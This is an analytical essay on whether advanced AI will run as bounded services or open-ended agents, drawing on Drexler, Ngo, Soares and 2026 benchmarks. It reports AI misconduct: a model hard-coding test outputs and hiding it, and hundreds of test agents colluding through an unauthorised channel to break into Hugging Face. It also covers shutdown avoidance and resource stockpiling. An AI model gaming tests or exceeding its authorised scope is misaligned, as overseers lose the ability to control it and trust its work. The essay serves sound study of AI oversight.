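OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. The system followed a strategy designed by engineers. It split each problem into its subtasks and wrote 10,000 programs for each one, then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs and ranked the groups to choose 50 submissions. It scored 213 points, close to the middle of the field.

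OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a more advanced general model. It received each problem whole and wrote about 1,000 programs, of which OpenAI submitted the 50 that had used the most computation. These submissions scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1,807 |
| o1-ioi, with a filter for programs that failed public tests | 2,092 |
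| o1-ioi, with the full hand-built strategy | 2,214 |
| o3, without the hand-built strategy | 2,724 |

During training, o3 developed its own strategy for answers that were hard to check. It often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, then compared the two programs' results.

But the models differed in more than their strategies. OpenAI had trained o3 with much more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the Olympiad test also had newer training data. A fair test would run o3 both with and without the hand-built strategy. On the one model that OpenAI tested both ways, the strategy added 407 rating points. So the comparison shows that a better model can make designed structure unnecessary within months, as Sutton would expect, but not that the structure does harm.

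Hand-built design did very well in the 2026 Olympiad. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a specialised Nvidia model working in a feedback loop. In each round, the model wrote at least 200 programs for a problem. The loop submitted ten of them and gave the model the scores, along with some of its earlier attempts. After five rounds the system had 535 points, compared with 498 for the best human. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, and it used up to 760 of Nvidia's processors.

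On the 2025 problems, specialised training raised a smaller model's score from 130 points to 291, and the loop raised it further to 468. Ficek and colleagues dropped one part of OpenAI's design. They showed the model all the subtasks together and let it decide which to attempt, and they report that this required far fewer programs.

Their specialist also learned from a general model, GLM-5.2, by training on its worked solutions. With a single attempt at each of the 2025 problems, GLM-5.2 earned 66 per cent of the points and the specialist 59 per cent. GLM-5.2 might therefore have done even better than the specialist in the same loop, so the specialist's victory over the human contestants doesn't show that it won because it was specialised.

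### When separate stages need fewer examples

Learned structure works best with plentiful data, but people sometimes need a guarantee that no realistic amount of data can provide. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua studied this problem for self-driving cars in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016). Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

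Suppose a car may miss a nearby vehicle at most once in a million encounters. By their formula, about 12 million tests without a single miss would give 95 per cent confidence that the car meets this standard. Now suppose the car has a camera and a radar, and misses a vehicle only when both do. The chance of that is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = c \times P(\text{camera misses}) \times P(\text{radar misses})$$

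Here c measures how much more likely the radar is to miss when the camera has missed. If the two fail independently, c is 1, and each sensor can miss one vehicle in 1,000. About 15,000 tests without a miss by either sensor would establish that rate.

The saving depends on c. If half of the camera's misses happen in heavy snow that also blinds the radar, c is about 500, and the car misses one vehicle in 2,000. Confirming from test results alone that joint failures are as rare as one in a million would again take millions of tests. Engineers can avoid these tests only by relying on what they already believe about the sensors, which may be wrong. The argument is a good reason to use separate stages where people understand the failures well, but in most office work and research they don't.

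More recent theory concerns teaching a model a procedure that applies one rule many times. According to *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), the number of training examples the model needs doesn't depend on the number of steps if the examples show every step, but can grow in proportion to it if they show only the final answer. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) states that no method that learns only from final answers can avoid this growth in the worst case.

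Learning only the answer can also take fewer examples than learning the rule that produces it. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs a family of rules that all give the same answer after two steps, so a learner needs no examples to predict the answer but many to identify the rule.

Nvidia's results fit the more common case. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions raised the smaller model's score on the 2025 problems from 22 to 25 per cent, while training on worked solutions raised it to 47 per cent. The worked solutions came from a stronger model, so showing the steps may not be the only reason they helped. But a single model can learn every step of a procedure, so these results support showing models the steps, not building a separate service for each one.

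### Modules with learned roles

Many of the largest language models already contain modules. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers consist of many small networks called experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a weight, and the layer uses only the few experts with the highest weights. The layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in K} p_i\,E_i(x)$$

where x is the model's internal representation of the token, K is the set of chosen experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i and p_i is its weight. The router and the experts learn together by predicting text, so nobody decides what each expert is for. Drexler's example of a translation system that chose from thousands of small networks works in the same way.

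Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) report in *EMO* that the modules called "experts" in standard models tend to specialise in things like prepositions and punctuation, rather than in subjects such as law or chemistry. When they tested a standard model on subjects such as physics and history, keeping only the quarter of its experts most relevant to each subject, its scores fell by about 10 percentage points. People therefore couldn't use the model's modules as separate services.

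Wang and colleagues then trained a model with the added rule that all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same pool. Documents usually stick to one subject, so groups of experts formed around subjects such as mathematics and code without anyone labelling the documents. The model lost only about 1 point when using only a quarter of its experts and 3 points when using an eighth. With all of them, it did about as well as the standard model. In earlier methods, developers assigned experts to subjects in advance, which Wang and colleagues say limits the whole model's performance.

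This supports Ngo's view that developers should let a system learn its own boundaries between modules. But it also suggests that learned modules can be comprehensible, because a small change in training produced parts that people could identify and run separately. The model had only 14 billion parameters, though, and a much larger one might behave differently.

### What different tasks share

Ngo's second claim is partly about how much training is needed. Suppose a business needs 1,000 services, each requiring 100 units of training in language and general knowledge, plus one unit for its own job. Training them all from scratch takes 101,000 units, while training a single system that learns the shared part once takes 1,100. In a neural network, the shared part consists largely of internal representations, such as the patterns that distinguish a river bank from a bank that lends money, which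 are useful for both translation and contract review.

A general model often doesn't need the extra unit. A company that wanted to sort complaints into its own eight categories once had to label many complaints and train a classifier. Now it can put a few labelled complaints in a prompt. The model's parameters stay the same, and it uses the examples as it would any earlier text. Pretraining encourages this ability because documents often establish a pattern and then continue it, so a model that picks up the pattern makes better predictions.

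*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are broad models that developers adapt to many uses, and gave the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task. Drexler has since acknowledged that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, and that language models show how one general technology can provide many services. He also accepts that this significantly weakens his argument that a unified system would be too complex, though he doesn't think it settles the matter.

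But the business could also reach 1,100 units by training the shared part once, copying it 1,000 times and adapting each copy to one job. Shared faculties are therefore a strong reason to start from one general model, but a weaker reason to use a single system for everything.

The way AI companies train models after the shared training is better evidence for a single system. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how its developers trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. These experts were whole models, unlike the small networks inside a mixture-of-experts model. The developers then trained one model to match them all. This model wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each token towards those of the experts. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used more than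 ten such teachers and that several other developers have used similar methods. These companies could have sold the separate experts and saved the expense of merging them. They presumably merged them because one model is easier to run or works better when a request crosses fields.

### Where specialists still do better

Recent tests of general and specialised models give mixed results. In *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, a general model with 35 billion parameters scored 36.7 per cent. After training on materials science, it scored 55.4 per cent, which is within the margin of error of GPT-6 Astra's 53.7 per cent. Specialisation let a fairly small model match one of the strongest general models, but the benchmark's developers also trained the specialised model, which may have given it an advantage.

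General models did better than specialised ones in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which tested models with questions about experimental evidence, including images. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent and the four specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent, but this comparison is less informative because the models differed in many other ways. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) made a closer comparison between two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model, and the one with extra medical training was worse at understanding medical jargon.

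The gain from specialisation can also be small. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) trained small models to identify relationships described in a text. Specialist models scored 0.772 on general texts and 0.789 on literary texts, while one model trained on both scored 0.753 and 0.763. Many companies would accept the lower scores to avoid maintaining two models.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts proteins' three-dimensional structure, is a stronger example for Drexler. Its inputs and outputs have little in common with ordinary text, so it gains less from the abilities that translation and contract review share. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) lists it with DeepMind's systems for games and mathematics as evidence that specialisation can produce superhuman ability. The paper acknowledges that this approach works best where developers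 can define the task precisely and check the answers, and that many fields don't allow this.

Even in such fields, a specialised model's lead can be brief. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal standard using formal languages, which let a computer check proofs. A year later, an advanced version of Google's general Gemini model reached gold-medal standard working in ordinary language.

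Belova and colleagues propose building "societies" of small specialised models. To assess a new drug, for example, an orchestrator would send some questions to a legal model and others to a biochemical one, then combine and check the answers. They expect this to use far less energy than a giant general model and to let people run expert systems on their phones. As evidence, they report that a medical model with 14 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on the hardest questions in a test. Those questions required connecting four or five medical relationships, whereas the model's training questions required at most three.

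That result is impressive for one specialist, but it doesn't test a society of specialists. The proposed models would exchange information through structures such as graphs of diseases, symptoms and treatments. If a patient's hesitation mattered but the graph couldn't represent it, the models would lose it, as the transcript lost the doubt about "fifteen". The orchestrator would also be a small model, and it would have to identify which fields a question involves before any specialist received it.

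### General models with specialised tools

Compound systems, which combine models with search engines, other programs or other models, are an intermediate option. Belova and colleagues describe one such system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in which a large general model breaks a theorem into smaller claims, a much smaller specialised model proves them, and the system assembles the results into a formal proof. AlphaGeometry similarly pairs a language model with a program that applies the rules of geometry.

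Ngo's argument about shared faculties is weak when applied to specialised tools. A proof checker needs almost none of a language model's knowledge, and a model that can write a line of code to multiply two long numbers gains little from learning to multiply them unaided. The most efficient arrangement may therefore be one general model that uses many specialised tools, rather than a single system that does everything itself or a large collection of narrow services.

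Even a general model may work better in a narrow role. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) compared ten leading models in a general setting and in settings specific to one field. Most did worse in the general setting, with average drops of 10 to 30 per cent. This supports Drexler's idea of giving each system a limited job, but that doesn't require a different model for each job.

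Shah has made points on both sides of this argument. In his summary of Drexler's report, he expected structured systems to arrive first and need less computing power, but thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. In the discussion that followed, he gave reasons why services could still outperform people, even if they needed many more examples to learn each task. They can specialise far more than people do, developers can make them very large, and they can pool what many users and copies have learned, whereas one person can't directly absorb another's experience.

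Shah was comparing services with humans, however. Pooled learning gives services no clear advantage over a general AI model, because the model's developers can also train it on everyone's experience. Size gives them no clear advantage either. The remaining possible advantage is specialisation, which sometimes helps a great deal and sometimes makes a model worse.

### A general model in a bounded job

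Ngo doubts that such a quick learner would still be a service, but he is too quick to infer what a system is trying to do from what it can do. A company can run a thousand copies of a general model at once, each on its own bounded job, without giving them a common project. Drexler's definition of a service limits the task, the resources and the time, but not what else the system could do.

The success of general models therefore counts against Drexler's expectation that systems would be specialised much more than it counts against bounded services. But it does remove one safeguard, because a general model working as a translator may know how to plan a cyberattack, which a system that can only translate can't do. The general model's safety depends on the limits people place on each job, and on whether they keep those limits when a longer, less supervised job would be more profitable.

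## From a general model to an open-ended agent

A general model that translates a letter and then stops is a service in Drexler's sense, even if it could do many other things. To become the agent Ngo expects, it would have to act without waiting for approval, stay with one project for a long time, direct other systems, and pursue a goal that is never finished. Writers have argued that competition, or the nature of difficult tasks, will lead to each of these changes. Their arguments are much stronger for some changes than for others.

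### When approval is the slowest step

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool, whereas an agent would make the same calculation and then drive the car.

Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools will lose to agents, partly because of Amdahl's law. Under this law, speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person causes half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed.

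Suppose a firm's software takes nine days to analyse a decision and its directors take one day to approve it. Cutting out the directors would save 10 per cent of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, the analysis takes about two hours, and the directors account for 92 per cent of the total time. Cutting them out would now make the firm's decisions twelve times as fast. As the software gets faster, removing the directors speeds up decisions by a larger factor.

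Something like this happened in "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly picked from moves the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided who won.

A similar change has begun in software development. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* both report that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as its model, Claude, writes more of the code. The headlines give different figures, but Anthropic's own figure for May 2026 was over 80 per cent of the code it merged.

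Amdahl's law also limits what firms gain by removing people. If directors spend a day deciding whether to build a factory that takes two years to complete, they add only about 0.1 per cent to the project's length. This supports Drexler's point that people can keep control of slow strategic decisions, though not of high-speed trading.

Ngo and Shah discussed a compromise in which an AI system does the work of a chief executive and a person only checks its decisions. Shah thought this need not slow a company much, because the system would do most of the thinking. Ngo replied that the person would then be like a board member, ready to stop the system while it ran the company. Shah answered that people have a good deal more control over today's chief executives than they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal.

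Ngo is probably right that checking will become superficial if the system is usually correct and the checker is busy. But removing approval changes who acts and can leave the goal unchanged. A trading program that buys and sells without approval can still have a fixed amount of capital and stop when the market closes.

### Systems that choose their own data

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, not just faster. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to look at, how long to think and which experiment to run next.

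Suppose doctors have two drugs for 1,000 patients. One cures 60 per cent and the other 40 per cent, but nobody knows which is which. Giving each drug to half the patients cures 500 on average. If the doctors instead try each drug on 50 patients and give the remaining 900 whichever did better, they cure about 586. Adaptive designs can also yield more precise estimates from the same number of patients, and Branwen says that gains of 50 per cent or more are possible.

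This is a good argument for letting systems act while they learn, but a much weaker one for giving them open-ended goals, because the trial ends with the thousandth patient. Branwen also uses "agency" very broadly, to include attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. A translation system that gives more weight to the verb selects how to compute, but it is no more directed at future outcomes than a system that weighs every word equally.

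He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting and just give advice. He notes that the proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

The proof shows what an agent could do, but an agent that could limit itself to advice may not do so, and a buyer cares about that too. By the same reasoning, a bank employee with access to every account is at least as useful as one with access to a single account, since she can ignore the others, yet banks still restrict access. Branwen accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to persist.

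### Long tasks and endless ones

In much of the disagreement about agents, people confuse a task's length with its lack of an end. As these assignments show, a long task can still have an end.

| Assignment | How far ahead it requires planning | Fixed end? | Fixed limit on means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build this bridge by 2031 for £200 million | Years | Yes | Yes |
| Get the highest mark in this exam, with no rules | Hours | Yes | No |
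| Keep recommending videos that people will watch | Often seconds | No | Yes, it can only rank videos |
| Maximise shareholder value | Decades | No | No |

Building the bridge takes persistence and long-term planning, but the task ends when the bridge opens. The video system's task never ends, yet the system may plan no further ahead than the next click. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler says that recommendation systems trained to hold people's attention have caused addiction and polarisation by doing what their makers selected them to do. So a system with an endless goal can do harm even without long-term planning.

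A fixed end doesn't make a long task safe either. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler writes that bounded tasks don't give rise to the subgoals that worry safety researchers, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. He points out that a job with a budget rewards using fewer resources. His claim about bounded tasks seems too strong for a job like the bridge. A system in charge of it could improve its chances of finishing by stockpiling steel or making itself hard to replace, and it would have five years to do so. The deadline limits how long such behaviour is useful but doesn't remove the reason for it.

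### Whether long tasks require wanting

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* that the two properties in his title are nearly the same. He says that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He makes no claim about what goes on inside the system. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people would say so if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in.

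Soares thinks long tasks require this kind of behaviour because plans keep running into obstacles. Someone who switched to a new aim at every setback would never finish a large engineering project. A system that can finish one must therefore be good at returning to its aim whatever gets in the way.

Some preliminary evidence points in this direction. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 (out of a maximum of 1) with scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. But better models tend to do better at almost everything, which could explain the correlation.

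Paul Christiano objected that Soares's definition doesn't capture the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous. A model may be excellent at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" and answer just as well when somebody replaces X with Y. Such a model may keep working towards X despite obstacles only because its prompt still names X. Christiano thought the argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between this harmless sense of wanting and a stronger one in which the system would resist a change of prompt.

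Soares answered part of this by arguing that nobody can get a complete plan from an adviser and then send the adviser away, because the plan would have to cover everything that might happen. Suppose a chess opponent has 30 possible replies at each turn. A plan that covers five replies in a row needs about 24 million branches, and one that covers ten needs about 590 trillion. A chess program therefore has to look at the board again after each move. Long tasks in an unpredictable world likewise need an intelligent system that stays involved.

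But a player can ask the chess program for one move at a time. Each request can go to a fresh copy that is given only the current position, and the play will be just as good. The player and the program together pursue checkmate throughout the game, but the program itself doesn't need to pursue anything beyond a single answer. One of Soares's examples of a long task, writing a series of books with plenty of foreshadowing, can work the same way. As Christiano noted, a writer can first decide what will happen, write it down, and add the hints later. The writer can then follow the plan from the notes at each sitting.

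This suggests a practical test, similar to Shah's test of changing the rules of tic-tac-toe, which is to change the instruction halfway through a job and see whether the system changes course. If it does, the goal was in the instruction, and people can control it. If it keeps working on the old job, or only pretends to switch, the goal has become part of the system. Another participant in the debate was willing to say that both systems want things and to treat control as a separate question. Whether we say the systems "want" things matters little, as long as nobody uses success at long tasks as evidence that people will lose control.

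Soares also argues that a system may end up pursuing something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. His example, discussed above in the comparison with evolution, is the human use of birth control. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model sometimes passed programming tests by returning the values the tests expected instead of solving the problem, and users reported that it hid this in other files. Training had rewarded passing tests, which usually but not always meant writing a good program.

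That is a failure of control, and it is evidence that a system may not pursue exactly what its prompt says. The unwanted goal was still bounded, because it was complete once the program passed its tests.

Soares's last step is that a system skilled at removing obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. A later review of his essay lists ways this might not happen, though it doesn't claim that any of them would be easy. A system could care about acting with integrity strongly enough to override its interest in finishing the job. Developers could build its drive to finish so that it doesn't extend to deceiving people. Or they could keep people involved and avoid building systems that finish long jobs alone.

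### What an orchestrator needs

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo worries about the orchestrator partly because of how developers would train it. He accepts that they can train many services to optimize only for their current task, but doubts this will work for a component that may need very long training episodes.

He was right that the component needs a broad understanding of the world, and general models now provide it. It is harder to say how anyone would train it on very long episodes. Developers who wanted to reward an orchestrator for running companies well over five years could put copies in charge of 1,000 companies at once, but they would wait five years for the first scores and another five to find out whether their changes had helped. Shah made this objection to training an AI chief executive by ordinary reinforcement learning, and concluded that developers would have to use some other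 method, which might not produce a goal-directed system.

One alternative is to reward the steps. A person could look at an hour of the orchestrator's work and judge how much it seems likely to help with a six-month project. The system would then learn to take actions that look sensible to a well-informed judge, rather than to bring about the result by any means that works. It might perform worse, though nobody knows by how much, because the judge will miss good ideas that look strange. A system could also learn from tasks of a few hours, which are easy to score, and then apply the same skills to longer ones.

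Training on short episodes doesn't guarantee short-term goals, but Shah argues that it pushes in that direction. If an orchestrator gets its score at the end of each quarter and uses the quarter to build up reserves for next year, it will score badly, and training will discourage the habit. This argument is persuasive when pursuing the long-term goal lowers the short-term score. But a system might serve a long-term goal best by scoring well now, and then its scores would look the same as those of a system with only short-term goals.

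Shah also suggested a way to use a powerful system without asking it to plan for the long term. A person decides each morning what the system should do, and the system plans and acts until the evening. Over a year, the person and the system could build a business, although the system never plans beyond the end of the day. Shah said this isn't automatically safe, since a very powerful system could do a lot of damage in a day. But his example shows that a system with a short horizon can produce long-term results if a person, or something else, supplies the direction.

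The weak point is people's limited time. A manager who has to instruct a hundred systems every morning will be tempted to give each of them a week's work instead, and later a month's. Each extension saves effort but gives people fewer chances to notice mistakes. Gradual extension is a more plausible route to long-running agents than a deliberate decision to build one, though it could stop at any point before a system is given a goal with no end.

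### Plans that someone else approves

Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, adapted his services to the arrival of general models. He no longer relies on each system being narrow. He relies on dividing a project into roles, any of which a very capable general model could fill:

- Planning: several models propose plans, and the organisation discards most of them.
- Choice: other models criticise the plans, and people choose one or ask for revisions.
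- Execution: separate agents carry out parts of the plan, each with a schedule and a budget.
- Assessment: other systems check the results, and people revise the plan.

In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler calls this a "Structured Agency Architecture" and says the agents that act are bounded "in authority and resources, not capability". At the drug company from the earlier example, one model might propose a trial in four countries, and another might object that a rival has booked the best hospitals. The directors choose a revised plan. An agent then gets 90 days and $2 million to recruit patients, and it can't change the plan or spend more.

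The arrangement answers the argument from approval better than Karnofsky's tool does. People approve the plan and leave individual actions to the agents, so a day of discussion every 90 days adds only about 1 per cent to the schedule. Drexler accepts that a single agent may be best for quick, narrow tasks such as driving. He recommends structured agency for consequential projects that combine many skills over a long time, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

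Readers raised the question of cost, and one commenter who favoured the scheme guessed that running extra models to compare and check each other's answers would take 10 to 20 times as much hardware. That matters little for a $10 million decision that uses $1,000 of computing, because multiplying the computing bill by 20 adds only about 0.2 per cent of the amount at stake. But a company that answers 100 million customer queries a year at a cent each would pay $20 million instead of $1 million. Companies will therefore probably drop the extra checks from routine work first. That may be tolerable if each query is minor, but an agent with access to customer accounts can do a lot of harm in routine work.

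Dividing an agent into parts may also reduce the quality of its work. *Decomposing Agency* discusses splitting an agent into its goals, awareness of its situation, ability to plan and ability to act. A comment there predicts that parts from different sources will work together less well than parts that developed together, but adds that it is hard to say how much less. The experiments on divided work suggest that the loss varies greatly from task to task. Using the same general model in every role should reduce the loss, but would also give the planner and its critics the same blind spots.

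Another objection is that the roles do little to make AI safer. Soares told Drexler that a system divided into services would either lack the heart of intelligence or contain one part intelligent enough to pose the whole problem again. The planner is the obvious candidate for that part. A planner with goals of its own could write plans that look attractive but serve those goals, and a critic would have to notice. Drexler proposes having planners compete, with differently trained critics and limited communication between them. That should help if their faults are different and the limits on communication hold.

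A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* asked why people couldn't just give a single agent a deadline and a budget. They could, so bounded tasks aren't unique to Drexler's arrangement. Separating the roles adds a second party who sees the plan before anyone carries it out, but it doesn't determine the aim. If a company's directors ask every quarter for whichever plan will raise the share price most, the company has an open-ended goal, and the directors are its only safeguard.

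Drexler says little about why someone might want to hand over that last decision too. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists the circumstances in which people would want agents among the important topics he leaves out. One critic of his model suggests an obvious customer, a person who wants a system to earn money with almost no supervision. Services can do all the productive work in an economy, but this customer doesn't want to choose between plans. He wants the system to keep increasing his bank balance, with no set limit.

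Demand for agents is high. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99 per cent of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing them. These developers were presumably thinking of software that processes invoices or fixes bugs, so the survey shows demand for systems that act on the world and finish their work. We don't know how many customers would pay extra for an open-ended agent, whose work never finishes.

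### How systems ran in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, the usual arrangement combined parts of both men's pictures. A company trained one general model and ran many copies of it, each on a task with a definite endpoint. Often another copy divided up the work and combined the results. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how these agents are built. A learned model handles the reasoning, while ordinary software stores the instructions, calls the tools and controls when the model runs again. The model and the software exchange text. In animals, by contrast, prediction is embedded in layers of control shaped by the consequences of action.

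This construction keeps much of the goal in files that people can read, edit or delete, including the instructions, the list of unfinished jobs and the notes from yesterday. The paper says that separating memory and control from the model helps with governance but can create bottlenecks and make the agent sensitive to details of the interface. It compares these agents with bounded services and with integrated agents, whose control is part of the learned system. Developers who want to remove the bottlenecks have a reason to move memory and control into the model. That would make any goal harder to inspect and replace, though it wouldn't create an open-ended goal.

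The jobs have grown longer. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure could be much higher.

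A long time horizon shows that a model can do difficult work without help. It doesn't show how long the model would keep pursuing something if nobody stopped it, because every task in the test has an end. A model with a long horizon also still fails often. Suppose, as a simplification, that mistakes that ruin a job come at a constant rate. A model with a 16-hour horizon then completes a one-hour job about 96 per cent of the time, but a 160-hour job, or four working weeks, only about once in a thousand attempts. If people or programs can check the work every hour and have the model redo any hour that went wrong, it can complete the 160-hour job in about 167 one-hour attempts.

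Unreliable models give companies a commercial reason, apart from safety, to use short, bounded jobs, because a failure then wastes less work. The watchmaker Hora had the same advantage over Tempus in Herbert Simon's parable, since he built his watches from subassemblies and lost little work when interrupted. This advantage will shrink as the models improve.

The share of work that an AI leads can grow quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain, but an increase that large is unlikely to be an artefact of the rating method.

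The Decoder describes three futures that Anthropic sketched in June. In one, progress levels off, and in another, AI improves itself without people. Anthropic placed itself on a middle path, where efficiency keeps rising and people keep control of the direction. On that path, a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, so each person would be responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000. In an eight-hour day, each would have between 29 seconds and about five minutes to supervise what one person used to do in a day. People could still set the priorities, but they couldn't review much of the work themselves.

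Drexler claims in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that events have supported his view, because compound systems now dominate, orchestration is now central, and "agentic" software organises work on tasks instead of pursuing goals of its own. He has a good case on some points and a poor one on others.

| Prediction | Made by | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems will do most of the work | Drexler, in 2019 | Mostly wrong, since general models fill most roles |
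| Systems will do bounded jobs, and people will choose the aims | Drexler | Largely right, though people check a shrinking share of the work |
| One system will reuse the same faculties for most tasks | Ngo | Right about the model, but many copies of it run separately |
| Companies will remove people because they slow things down | Ngo and Branwen | Right about many steps, not yet about priorities |
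| Systems that succeed at long tasks will persist despite obstacles | Soares | Right within a task |
| The first strongly superhuman system will have open-ended goals | Ngo | Too early to test |

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The strongest evidence against taking comfort in these arrangements comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber security skills. Each agent had a bounded assignment and was supposed to be isolated from the others. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, their main aim was apparently to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

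This resembles the exam with no rules from the table of assignments. The agents seem to have pursued a narrow goal connected with their score and ignored the limits on how they could pursue it. A chess program that took over other computers to play a better game would be an extreme version of the same problem. A service in Drexler's sense uses bounded resources, but the people who ran this test mostly just assumed the bounds.

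The incident also weakens the assumption that many separate copies are safer than one large agent. Drexler expects practical systems to prevent collusion by giving their components opposing roles, different training and limited communication. OpenAI's agents were a poor test of opposing roles and different training, because they all did the same kind of job and none had been assigned to catch the others. They did fairly test limited communication, and the isolation failed. For a while, hundreds of bounded agents behaved like a single larger one, though nobody had appointed an orchestrator.

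None of this requires an open-ended goal. Curiosity about a scoring program makes sense as part of trying to do well in the test, and METR's explanation doesn't depend on any aim that would outlast the test. To show an open-ended goal, investigators would need other evidence, such as agents that kept seeking access after they learned that the test was over, or that pursued the same end in unrelated jobs. The attack on Hugging Face's computers was real even though, on the most natural reading, the systems behind it were trying too hard at a bounded task.

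In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to release in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised. Going beyond that scope can be as ordinary as changing files that nobody asked it to change, so this too is evidence about limits on means, and we can infer very little from it about long-term aims.

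The decision partly supports Drexler, because a developer selected for systems that stay within bounds and gave up sales, at least for a while, when a model didn't. It also partly supports Soares, because OpenAI presumably wanted a model that respected its limits, and training a more capable one hadn't produced that automatically.

How long developers keep making such decisions depends partly on their rivals. The Next Web reports that Anthropic wants a verifiable way for several laboratories in several countries to slow down together, because a laboratory that paused alone would only change who leads. A company that holds back a model because it exceeds its scope has the same problem if a competitor sells a model that exceeds its scope just as often.
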